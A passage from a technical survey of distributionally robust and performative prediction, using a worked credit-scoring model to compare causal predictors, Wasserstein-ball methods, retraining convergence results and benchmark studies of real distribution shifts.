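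The lender cannot detect the mistake by collecting more data of the same kind. If the noise is Gaussian, the reversed model with Y := ⅔X2 + noise (variance ⅔) and X1 := ½Y + noise (variance ½) produces the same joint distribution as the original. To tell the two models apart, the lender needs an intervention, data from several environments or outside knowledge.

These papers mostly address errors in the equations. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if an estimated ground cost approaches the true one at a rate of N^(−η), the excess worst-case loss shrinks at that rate or at 1/√N, whichever is slower. Felekis and colleagues note that errors in estimated coefficients disappear as the sample grows. Neither result covers a graph with a reversed arrow, because the estimated cost then converges to the wrong cost.

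Felekis and colleagues also tested their method on data that violated its assumptions. They made the equations nonlinear while keeping the same graph, or matched some interventions in the detailed model to the wrong ones in the simple model. In a linear model of lung cancer diagnosis, the errors were:

| Method | Wrong matching | Nonlinear equations |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust version | 305.5 | 338.7 |
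| Robust, radius 0.11 from the theorem | 459.1 | 500.1 |
| Robust, best radius tested (4) | 304.1 | 327.4 |

They conclude that robustness to changes in the noise often extends to errors in the model. These results support that conclusion only when the radius is well chosen, and even then the gain is small. With the radius from the theorem, the method did about 50% worse than with no robustness.

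*Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2020) avoids specifying a graph by learning the ground cost from several environments. It assigns a low cost to moving features whose relation to the target appears unstable. If the lender's bureaus differ in how they record X2, the result could be close to the X2-only ball. But like anchor regression, the method can't detect that a feature is unstable if that feature has never shifted in the training data.

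### Hidden causes

Hidden common causes affect the X2-only ball less than the other constructions. If poor health affects both income and financial trouble, the coefficient of X1 is not causal, but an intervention on X2 still leaves the joint distribution of X1 and Y unchanged, so the certificate holds. The constructions that recover noise terms from the equations assume no hidden common causes. If there are any, the equations fitted to the data are not the causal ones, and the ball has the wrong centre.

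For a single treatment, the data can limit how much a hidden cause matters. Jung and Kang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding*, compare the observed outcomes of treated people with the outcomes if everybody were treated. Suppose that, among borrowers with the same records, a share e received a payment holiday. If all of them had received one, the outcomes for that share would be those already observed, and only the remaining 1 − e could differ. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most 1 − e between the observed and interventional distributions, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the interventional distribution to the observed one is at most −log e. For e = 0.8, these limits are 0.2 and about 0.22.

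This gives an ambiguity set a radius without a causal model of the hidden variable. Jung and Kang's divergences compare probabilities and don't limit how far the unknown outcomes may lie from the observed ones. If outcomes range from 0 to 1, the same argument bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance by 1 − e, but for unbounded outcomes it gives no finite radius. The argument also requires that some people have already received the treatment. If no applicant has tried a particular way of gaming the score, e is zero and the data place no useful limit on its effect.

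## When deploying a model changes its data

The methods discussed so far guard against shifts but do not account for the lender's part in causing them. Perdomo and colleagues focus on that part, and call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A lender that retrains its score every year to keep up with changes in its applicants may be reacting to the effects of last year's score. To predict the next change, it needs to know how the data depend on the model.

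*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people do. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Credit scoring is more complicated because it involves a separate prediction for each person, and people can change their features as well as their outcomes.

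### The distribution map

The distribution map D assigns to each set of model parameters θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that results from deploying the model. Perdomo and colleagues note that D(θ) can be read causally, as the interventional distribution after a hard intervention that sets the parameters to θ. The definition does not require a causal graph, but it does assume that the same model always produces the same data distribution, whatever came before, which is doubtful for agents that act in sequence.

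Sensitivity limits how strongly the data respond. The map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models,

W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Perdomo and colleagues derive such a map for credit scoring from a simple model of how applicants game the score. Suppose the score is linear with weights θ, and higher scores mean higher predicted risk. An applicant who changes their features from x to x′ gets utility θ·(x − x′) − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), where the first term is the drop in their score and the second is a penalty for changing their features. The best choice is x′ = x − εθ, so every applicant lowers each feature by ε times its weight, which does not change whether they default.

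In the worked model, let applicants game only the card balance, with ε = 4. A score with weights (b1, b2) then produces

X2 := Y + V − 4·b2.

The W1 and W2 distances between the data from two scores are therefore both four times the difference in their weights on X2.

### Stable and optimal models

Two notions of a good model that agree when the data distribution is fixed can differ when deployment changes it. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ), the data distribution that deploying θ produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on its own data, E[ℓ(Z; θ)] with Z drawn from D(θ).

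With b1 = 1 − b2, the performative risk in the worked model is

(1 − b2)² + b2² + 16·b2⁴.

The last term is the square of b2 × 4b2, the amount by which gaming moves the prediction. The stable model is the best one when the shift it causes is held fixed. For a fixed shift of size a, the best weight on X2 is 1/(2 + a²). Here a = 4b2, so stability requires b2 = 1/(2 + 16·b2²), which gives b2 ≈ 0.295. The optimal weight is lower because reducing b2 also reduces gaming. Setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives 32·b2³ + 2·b2 = 1, so b2 = ¼.

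| Model | Weights on (X1, X2) | Size of the shift it causes | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the original data | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Causal predictor | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Performatively stable | (0.705, 0.295) | 1.18 | 0.705 |
| Performatively optimal | (0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.6875 |
| Best in a features-only ball of radius 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |

These figures depend on the model having no intercept. A lender that refitted with an intercept would learn the average shift and subtract it, which would bring the least-squares error back to 0.5. But if applicants' changes instead vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 4·b2, the figures in the table hold with or without an intercept.

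Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the gap between stability and optimality by splitting the performative risk in two. If the current data come from a model φ, the performative risk of a new model θ is its loss on D(φ) plus the change in that loss when the data move from D(φ) to D(θ). Reducing the first part is learning, and reducing the second is steering. The optimal model fits the data from before any gaming less well than the stable model does, with a loss of 0.625 rather than 0.584, but it provokes less gaming, which adds 0.0625 to its loss rather than 0.121.

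Steering can also harm the people concerned. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a feature X is −1 or 1 and the probability of the outcome is ½ + (μ + εθ)X, while the model predicts ½ + θX. The prediction is partly self-fulfilling, as when a high interest rate causes defaults. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable model correctly predicts a probability of 0.75 for people with X = 1. The optimal model predicts 0.83 and raises the true probability to 0.77. Its exaggeration makes outcomes more predictable, so the squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

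### When a certificate carries over

A certificate doesn't depend on what caused the data to shift, so it also covers a shift that the model itself causes, as long as D(θ) lies inside the ball.

Sensitivity gives a sufficient radius. Suppose the training data came from an earlier model θ₀ and the sample is within ε_N of D(θ₀). By the triangle inequality, a ball around the sample contains D(θ) if its radius is at least

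ε_N + ε‖θ − θ₀‖.

For a loss with Lipschitz constant L in the data, the performative risk of θ is therefore at most its expected loss on D(θ₀) plus Lε‖θ − θ₀‖. This bounds the steering term without modeling how people respond. Squared error on unbounded data needs a version of sensitivity that uses W2, though the two versions agree in the worked model.

The lender needs a radius to choose a model, but the right radius depends on the model it chooses. Suppose the old score ignored card balances, and the lender calculates that the least-squares score would shift X2 by 2. It therefore optimises over a features-only ball of radius 2, and the resulting model predicts zero for everyone. Nobody then has a reason to game the score, so the radius was far too large, and the error of 2 is the worst in the table. A radius of 1 is too small, because the best weights, (0.21, 0.35), cause a shift of 1.4.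 The data then leave the ball, and the certificate no longer applies. The radius and the shift are equal at about 1.17, with weights of (0.17, 0.29). The certificate of 1.77 is then valid, but the actual error is 1.00, no better than that of the causal predictor.

The lender can avoid this circularity by letting the radius vary with the candidate model during the optimisation. The radius becomes 4|b2|, so the features-only penalty is 4|b2|·‖b‖. The causal predictor is then the best choice, with a certificate of 1, because borrowers have no reason to manipulate a card balance that the score ignores, so the radius is zero. If the ball lets only X2 move, the penalty is 4·b2² and the best weights are (0.89, 0.11), with a certificate of 0.89 and an actual error of 0.81. That error is still above the optimum of 0.6875 because the ball allows any change to X2 of the given size, not just the uniform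 shift that occurs.

All these calculations use the number 4, which the lender cannot learn from data produced by a single score. The lender has to either deploy at least two scores with different weights on X2 or assume something about applicants' costs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* classifies settings in this field by how much information about the distribution map is available.

### When retraining converges

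A lender that knows nothing about the map can still retrain. It deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to that data and repeats. Any model this process settles on is performatively stable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles under three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, so it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ.
- The loss is β-smooth, so its gradient in the parameters changes by at most β per unit change in the data or the parameters.
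- The distribution map has sensitivity ε < γ/β.

Retraining then converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof. If two deployed models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd in W1. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the average gradient of the loss then differs by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, this change in the gradient moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. If this bound is less than d, repeated retraining converges to a fixed point.

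None of the conditions can simply be dropped. For instance, Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even when sensitivity is tiny. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces the outcome y = εθ, where ε is small and positive. If θ is positive, −1 minimizes the loss on the resulting data, and if θ is negative, 1 does, so retraining alternates between the two forever. This loss is convex, which is enough for ordinary training but not for convergence here. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most earlier work on convergence relies on the same sensitivity condition.

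The worked model falls outside the theorem because the gradient of squared error has no finite β on unbounded data, but retraining still converges. Starting from least squares, the weight on X2 goes 0.50, 0.17, 0.41, 0.21, 0.37 and so on, and its swings around 0.295 eventually shrink by about 18% a round. The weight swings because the lender overreacts each time, cutting the weight when gaming is heavy and raising it again when the gaming subsides. Retraining converges only if applicants respond by less than about 5.7 times the weight. In the worked model they respond by 4 times the weight, but if they responded by 6 times, the weight would end up alternating between 1/3 and 1/6.

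Convergence also helps with the circularity of the radius. When the lender moves from least squares to the next model, with weights (5/6, 1/6), the data move by 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, and the sensitivity bound gives a radius of 1.89. The required radius shrinks as the steps between models shrink. At the stable model, the lender needs a radius only to cover sampling error, because the training data already come from the model it deploys.

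### Stable models can be bad

Stability is a limited guarantee. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it produces never contradict it but do not show how another model would perform once deployed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too loose to be informative. In one version of the paper's example, θ lies between −1 and 1, deploying θ produces the data point z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Both γ and β are 1, so the retraining theorem applies. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0. But the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is highest at 0, so retraining leads to the worst permitted model. The distance bound is 1.5, which rules out no permitted θ because none is more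 than 1 away from 0.

They also find that direct optimisation is tractable when the performative risk is convex. Under an extra condition on the map, the risk is convex whenever ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining, but may not be above that level. For some maps that shift or rescale the data linearly in θ, it is convex however strong the response. The worked model is an example, since 16·b2⁴ stays convex if any other positive number replaces 16.

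Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic therefore recommend first estimating the distribution map, then minimising the performative risk it implies. In the worked model, the lender could try two weights on X2, compare the average balances to learn the factor of 4, and go straight to (0.75, 0.25). But it must then deploy scores partly as an experiment, and trust its model of the response.

### Robust versions

Three groups of researchers have combined performative prediction with DRO. They differ in where they centre the ball, which determines what the radius has to cover.

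*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) starts with an estimated distribution map and places a ball around the data distribution it predicts for each candidate model. If the true distribution always lies within these balls, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the true performative risk. The radius only has to cover errors in the estimated map. If the lender believes that applicants respond by 4 times the weight b2, and the true factor is between 2 and 6, a Wasserstein version would need a radius of 2|b2|, half the radius needed for a ball around the ungamed data when the factor is 4.

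Xue and Sun use balls based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and name the Wasserstein version as future work. To choose the radius, they list the maps they want to guard against, fit the model at different radii, and pick the smallest radius that covers all of those maps at the fitted model. The radius needed depends on the fitted model, which in turn depends on the radius. Checking coverage after the fit handles this circularity and avoids covering models they will not deploy. In a credit-scoring simulation, they assumed a response factor of 0.5 when the true one could be higher or lower. The robust model had a lower worst-case loss than the ordinary optimum when the possible error was large. When the assumed map is exactly right, the ordinary optimum is better by definition.

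Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, instead centre the set on data from the last deployed model and retrain repeatedly against the worst case. Their analysis uses the link between DRO and regularisation. If the worst-case loss equals the training loss plus a penalty that is itself ρ-strongly convex, retraining converges whenever

ε < (γ + ρ)/β.

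Robust retraining thus allows the data to respond more strongly to the model than ordinary retraining does. For one type of Wasserstein ball, the penalty is the radius times a Lipschitz constant times the squared length of the weight vector plus a constant, so ρ grows in proportion to the radius. This benefit depends on the ground cost. The more familiar penalty r‖b‖ is not strongly convex, so ρ = 0 and the condition is unchanged.

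Jia and colleagues trained on 200 borrowers, tested on about 3,600 and repeated the experiment 50 times. The robust method converged faster than ordinary retraining. Its predictions were barely better when applicants responded weakly, but consistently better when they responded strongly. The robust method still diverged when the response was too strong.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) lets the size of the ball depend on the model by replacing the radius with the penalty from strong duality, written as a function of the model, λ(θ). In each round, the method moves the data points as the opponent in the duality formula would, then fits the next model to the moved points. Besides sensitivity, strong convexity and smoothness, the proof assumes bounded data, a λ(θ) that varies smoothly, and a λ high enough for each point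 to have a single best destination. The last condition again confines the method to fairly small balls.

Their convergence condition is stricter than the one for ordinary retraining, in contrast to the result of Jia and colleagues. If γ, β and the loss's other smoothness constants are all 1 and λ is fixed at 2, ordinary retraining converges for sensitivities below 1, but the robust theorem guarantees convergence only below ½. The robust condition is stricter because a new model also changes where the opponent moves the points, which adds a second source of feedback. Both theorems give sufficient conditions, so the stricter one does not prove that the robust method is less stable in practice.

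Wang and colleagues tested sensitivities of 1, 10, 60 and 100, and the method converged within 20 rounds at each. After applicants had responded, ordinary training was the most accurate at zero sensitivity, but both the Wasserstein method and a Kullback–Leibler method were more accurate at every positive value tested, up to 80. In the convergence tests, λ(θ) was 30 + 0.1‖θ‖², so models with larger weights got smaller balls, although larger weights provoke more gaming. The ball can therefore only be a margin for noise and sampling error around data that already reflect the last model, because its size does not track the model's own effect.

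These simulations give less support than the same number of independent tests would. All three groups, like Perdomo and colleagues before them, used the same public credit dataset and the same response formula, x − εθ. This formula moves everyone by the same amount, and an intercept can undo that kind of gaming. None of the simulations used data on how real applicants respond to a score.

### Strong feedback and stable signals

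Most convergence results need the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops that requirement for a particular kind of feedback. He assumes that the average outcome for people with features X is

α·f*(X) + β·h(X),

where h is the deployed prediction and f* is a stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. The coefficient β now measures the strength of the feedback and has nothing to do with smoothness. For a lender, f* could be a borrower's underlying risk relative to the average, and β the extra risk that comes from higher interest rates. The model may also change how common each type of applicant is, by any amount, as long as no type appears or disappears. No Wasserstein distance limits this change. Gaming usually violates the assumption, however, because it alters what a given card balance implies about default.

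Suppose the lender retrains with squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. The best new prediction is the average outcome divided by 1 + δ:

next prediction = (α·f* + β·current prediction)/(1 + δ).

This converges from any starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ, and the limit is α·f*/(1 + δ − β). A strong enough penalty therefore stabilises any amount of feedback.

With α = 1 and β = 3, the model's influence is three times as strong as the signal's. Without a penalty, the predictions start at zero and then go to 1, 4, 13 and 40 times the signal. With a penalty of δ = 6, they go to 0.14, 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24, and settle at 1/(7 − 3) = 0.25 times the signal. But the average outcome is 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 times the signal, seven times the prediction. If a borrower's underlying risk of default is 4 percentage points above average, the lender predicts a risk 1 point above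 average, and the actual risk is 7 points above.

The retraining has converged, but the predictions are wrong, and the limit is stable only for the penalised loss. For plain squared error, the stable prediction is α·f*/(1 − β), or −0.5 times the signal. It is perfectly accurate on average, since the outcome is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 times the signal. It is also perverse, because borrowers with the highest underlying risk get the lowest predicted risk, and the resulting low interest rates make the prediction come true. Hardt shows that a lender can calculate this stable prediction from three successive models, because β equals the ratio of successive changes multiplied by 1 + δ. In the example, the ratio is 3/7 and 1 + δ is 7, so β is 3.

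Hardt claims only that retraining recovers the direction of the signal, so it ranks people correctly even though the predicted values are wrong. A correct ranking is enough for a video platform choosing which video to show first, but a lender setting interest rates also needs accurate values. The ranking itself can be wrong if feedback is stronger for some people than for others. With δ = 6, a borrower with a signal of 1 and feedback of 3 gets a prediction of 0.25, while a riskier borrower with a signal of 1.2 and feedback of 1 gets 0.20 and so looks safer.

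The same trade-off applies to robust retraining that uses a penalty to achieve stability. In the method of Jia and colleagues, a large enough radius can satisfy the convergence condition at any sensitivity, but only by shrinking the weights. In Hardt's example, retraining converges for any δ above 2. At δ = 6, the squared gap between the average outcome and the prediction is 2.25 times the squared signal, while for a lender that predicts zero for everybody it equals the squared signal. A stronger penalty brings the two closer, but no penalty that makes retraining converge does better than predicting zero.

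## What measured distribution shifts look like

The tests of robust performative prediction all assumed the same formula for how applicants respond to a score. Natural shifts, such as the differences between two states or two years, are better documented, although the models under test mostly did not cause them. These shifts bear on the dispute between the Wasserstein-ball and causal approaches. A modest ball is enough if real shifts are small in the chosen distance, while the minimax theorem favours the causal predictor if they are strong interventions that leave the target's own equation unchanged. Real shifts may also meet neither condition.

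### Causal features against all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal approach on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of them come from the collection that *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* introduced. Each task divides its data into domains, so that a model can learn in some and face others as new. Nastl and Hardt consulted medical and social research to classify the features:

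- **Causal.** The feature almost certainly affects the target, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- **Arguably causal.** This larger set adds features that plausibly affect the target, including those where causation may run both ways.
- **Anti-causal.** The target almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

Education and former smoking count as causal for diabetes. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin therapy can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal.

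They then trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and DRO methods, and compared the best ones for each set of features.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features gave the highest accuracy in new domains, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features did at least as well as causal ones, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features mostly just predicted the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
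| All features lost significantly less accuracy in new domains than causal ones | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to causal ones raised accuracy in new domains | 5 of 5 |
| Causal learning methods beat ordinary models with arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

Accuracy fell less with causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common label for everyone. Methods for finding causes did not help either. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it returned any causes in only one.

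The result for anti-causal features is odd, because on their own they did no better than a constant prediction. A likely reason is that the most accurate prediction depends only on which label is more probable. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and high blood pressure raises the probability to 30%. The best guess is still "no" for everybody. But for someone whose other features already imply a probability of 40%, equally strong evidence raises it to about 72% and changes the best guess to "yes".

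### Misclassified features, mild shifts and hidden causes

Nastl and Hardt checked whether misclassified features could explain their results by removing each causal feature in turn, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets in every task. Subsets clearly beat the full feature set in only one task, ASSISTments, which involves predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Accuracy in new domains improved there when the model ignored which skill the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not favour causal predictors.

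These checks cannot correct for unrecorded causes. The causal sets are also very small in some tasks. The set for hospital mortality contains only 5 of 7,491 features. The experiments therefore compare all features with the known causes, whereas the theorem concerns the complete set of causes.

Another possibility is that the shifts were too mild. In the worked model, least squares beats the causal predictor until X2 shifts by about 0.8 standard deviations. Nastl and Hardt agree that causal features need a strong shift to do better, and found this in their own simulations. They don't dispute the theory, only how often its assumptions hold in such data. They think its proponents now have to find real benchmarks where causal methods do better. They suggest two candidates, one of which is predicting hospital deaths across a change in the clinical information system. That change resembles a credit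 bureau changing how it records balances.

The minimax theorem concerns the worst distribution in a large set, while a benchmark contains only a few distributions, which may not belong to that set. The full feature set's sixteen wins therefore do not contradict the theorem, which gives no reason to expect its worst case in practice. Averages can also hide differences in the worst case. The method in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), which uses causal structure, was competitive with other methods on average accuracy across domains but beat all of them in the worst domain. The gap between the two measures can be large for ordinary models. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the pretrained model TabICL has a mean score of 73.6 over five benchmarks but a worst-group score of 47.5.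 For XGBoost, a standard tree ensemble, the figures are 72.9 and 46.0.

The best-supported objection is that the target's own mechanism changes. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists expect this. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less so in California. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) traces such changes to hidden variables that affect both the features and the target and are distributed differently across environments. Extra features then help, even if they are not causes, because they carry information about the hidden variables. For the same reason, least squares predicts better than the causal predictor under an unrecorded shift of Y in the worked model.

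Reddy and colleagues also simulate a case where Y rises with X inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data shows it falling. Invariant risk minimisation and a DRO method that minimises the worst group's loss also get the direction wrong. Adding either a feature that tracks the hidden variable or summary statistics of X for each environment improves predictions. In their analysis, the best predictor has to learn relationships specific to each environment, but methods that look only for invariant relationships discard these.

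### Separating changes in features from changes in outcomes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of a model's lost accuracy comes from each kind of change. An X-shift changes how common different feature values are. A Y|X-shift changes the distribution of the outcome given the features. To separate them, Liu and colleagues use a method that compares outcomes on a shared distribution of features, with density proportional to

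p(x)·q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the densities of the features in the old and new domains. The shared distribution gives most weight to people who are common in both.

Suppose 80% of a lender's old applicants are salaried and 20% are self-employed, and the new applicants have the reverse proportions. The score is wrong for 10% of salaried people in both domains, but for 30% of self-employed people in the old domain and 40% in the new one. Its overall error rises from 14% to 34%. The shared distribution is half salaried and half self-employed. On it, the error is 20% with the old outcomes and 25% with the new ones, so the Y|X-shift accounts for 5 points of the 20-point rise and the X-shift for the other 15.

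Liu and colleagues applied this method to census, traffic-accident and taxi data. They looked at 169 pairs of domains in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these pairs, the Y|X-shift accounted for more than half of the loss, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. They also examined seven pairs in detail, including one with an X-shift that they created by changing the mix of ages. The last column shows how well a straight line fitted across models predicts accuracy in the new domain from accuracy in the old one.

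| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
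| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

When Y|X-shifts dominate, a model's accuracy in the old domain is a poor predictor of its accuracy in the new one, and for accidents it has almost no predictive value.

A Y|X-shift can occur without any change in the target's equation. When applicants in the worked model shift X2 by 2, the equation for Y stays the same, but the best prediction from both features falls from (X1 + X2)/2 to (X1 + X2)/2 − 1. The method would count this as a Y|X-shift, although it is the kind of intervention that favours the causal predictor. Liu and colleagues suspect that the shifts they measured come from missing features, such as local economic conditions, rather than from shifts in the target's effects. Nastl and Hardt's results support this, because strong shifts in the effects should have let causal features win somewhere, and they did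 not. This evidence is indirect, since the two studies' data only partly overlap.

Nastl and Hardt offer a different explanation for some tasks. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor that uses all features is the same in every domain. This cannot be the full explanation where Y|X-shifts are large, but it may fit their diabetes task, which divides a US health survey by race. Liu and colleagues compared demographic groups in the same survey and found that a model trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model trained on that group.

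Neither kind of shift has a fixed size in Wasserstein distance. If 10% of borrowers default instead of repaying while their features stay the same, and changing an outcome has a ground cost of 1, the distribution moves by at most 0.1 in W1 distance. A small ball would therefore contain a shift that could lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. A ball that allows only features to change would exclude that shift if the overall default rate changed. A lender cannot choose the radius from lost accuracy alone.

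### How DRO methods performed

Liu and colleagues compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The results of the DRO methods varied widely with their settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. Tree ensembles were competitive but also lost a lot of accuracy.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the study, expanded the comparison to 8 datasets, 172 pairs of domains and 45 methods. Y|X-shifts were still the most common kind, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The model class, such as a particular tree ensemble, and how its settings were tuned mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius. *Wild-Tab* (2023) found a similar result for models that predict numbers instead of labels, with ordinary training rivalling the best of ten methods designed for new domains.

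These benchmark comparisons test whether the chosen model does better on the shifts that actually occurred. They do not show that any certificate was false, since a model with a valid certificate can still predict badly. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies the same performance question in theory, by bounding the excess loss of DRO and ordinary training in the new domain. The bounds allow for robust methods to do better.

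### When a few labelled samples make causal knowledge useful

Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the new domain helps a great deal. Shen and colleagues also use data from the new domain, to choose the strength of protection in an extension of DRIG. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, calculate how many labelled samples it takes before causal knowledge pays off in linear regression. Their procedure starts from a list of feature sets that might be invariant:

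1. Fit a regression for each feature set on the old data.
2. Fit a fresh regression on half of the new samples, and discard the candidates that differ from it by more than sampling error would explain. If none survive, use the fresh regression.
3. Combine the survivors into a weighted average using the other half, discard those too far from the average, and repeat until no more drop out.

The margin Δ of a candidate is its expected loss in the new domain minus that of the best candidate. Suppose there is plenty of old data and the best candidate is close to the best linear predictor for the new domain. With n new samples and K candidates left after step 2, the procedure matches the best candidate if every other candidate's margin is at least of order

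log K / n.

The procedure of Kostin and colleagues also never does worse than the usual error rate of a fresh regression, which is of order d/n for d features and n labelled samples. The theorem requires n of at least order d·log d, so a lender with hundreds of features still needs hundreds of labelled cases. Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new samples has a weaker guarantee, which needs margins of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants, a margin of 0.01 requires about 100 samples for the procedure and 10,000 for this simpler method.

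They prove a matching lower bound for two candidates, even with unlimited old data. If n is below a constant divided by Δ, then for any algorithm there are domains where, with at least some fixed probability, its loss exceeds the best possible predictor's by at least Δ/8. When the margin is tiny, though, choosing the wrong candidate adds very little loss.

Their main example has two causes of Y and two effects. Both causes and one effect shift by t, while the other effect keeps its equation. The expected losses in the new domain are:

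| Shift t | All features | Causes only | Causes and the stable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.22 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4.33 | 1 | 0.50 |

The full set of features is best for small shifts, and the causes together with the stable effect are best for large ones. The causes alone are never best. The margin between the first and last columns is 0.056 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3, so distinguishing those two predictors takes about 15 times as many samples at t = 1.

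In simulations of this example, prior causal knowledge mattered most for medium shifts. For these shifts, with only four new samples, the procedure did worse than the predictor based on the causes and the stable effect, and a longer list of candidates made it worse still. The problem was smaller with eight samples. For large shifts, the procedure found a good predictor even when the list contained every subset of the features, because the bad candidates were easy to reject.

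Kostin and colleagues also ran tests on real data. One used a light tunnel, a device with a lamp, polarisers and sensors, in which experimenters can intervene on known variables. Under a new intervention, the model trained on the old data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure did well with few labelled samples. In a second test, the task was to predict brightness from camera images taken inside the tunnel. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO produced similar models with large errors. The new procedure performed close to its best candidate or a model fitted to the new samples, whichever was better.

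These tests show that ordinary training can fail under strong interventions outside simulations. But the experimenters made the interventions themselves, so the tests don't measure how often such shifts arise naturally. Kostin and colleagues had no usable causal knowledge for a third test, on gene activity in human cells. Invariant causal prediction accepted none of the feature sets, probably because many genes were unmeasured, so the researchers gave their procedure all 512 subsets.

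## Whether robust behaviour requires a causal model

Causal features rarely helped in the benchmarks, but *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a growing consensus that robust decisions rely on some knowledge of the mechanisms behind the data. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim. It shows that any agent that adapts well enough to a large set of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

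This need not conflict with Wasserstein DRO, which gives guarantees against interventions without requiring a causal graph, because the two theories have different definitions of robustness.

### Bounded loss and bounded regret

A policy is a rule that turns an agent's observations into decisions, so a predictor is one kind of policy. DRO chooses a single policy and bounds its loss. Richens and Everitt bound a policy's regret, which is how far its expected utility falls below that of the best policy in the same environment.

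A policy can have a low bound on its loss and still have high regret. Predicting zero for every applicant has an error of 2 however much applicants change their card balances, and it requires no knowledge of the environment. But if X2 shifts by 2, the best predictor for the new data has an error of ½, so predicting zero has a regret of 1.5 when utility is minus the squared error. Conversely, if a recession makes defaults much harder to predict, every policy has a high loss, but the best one still has zero regret.

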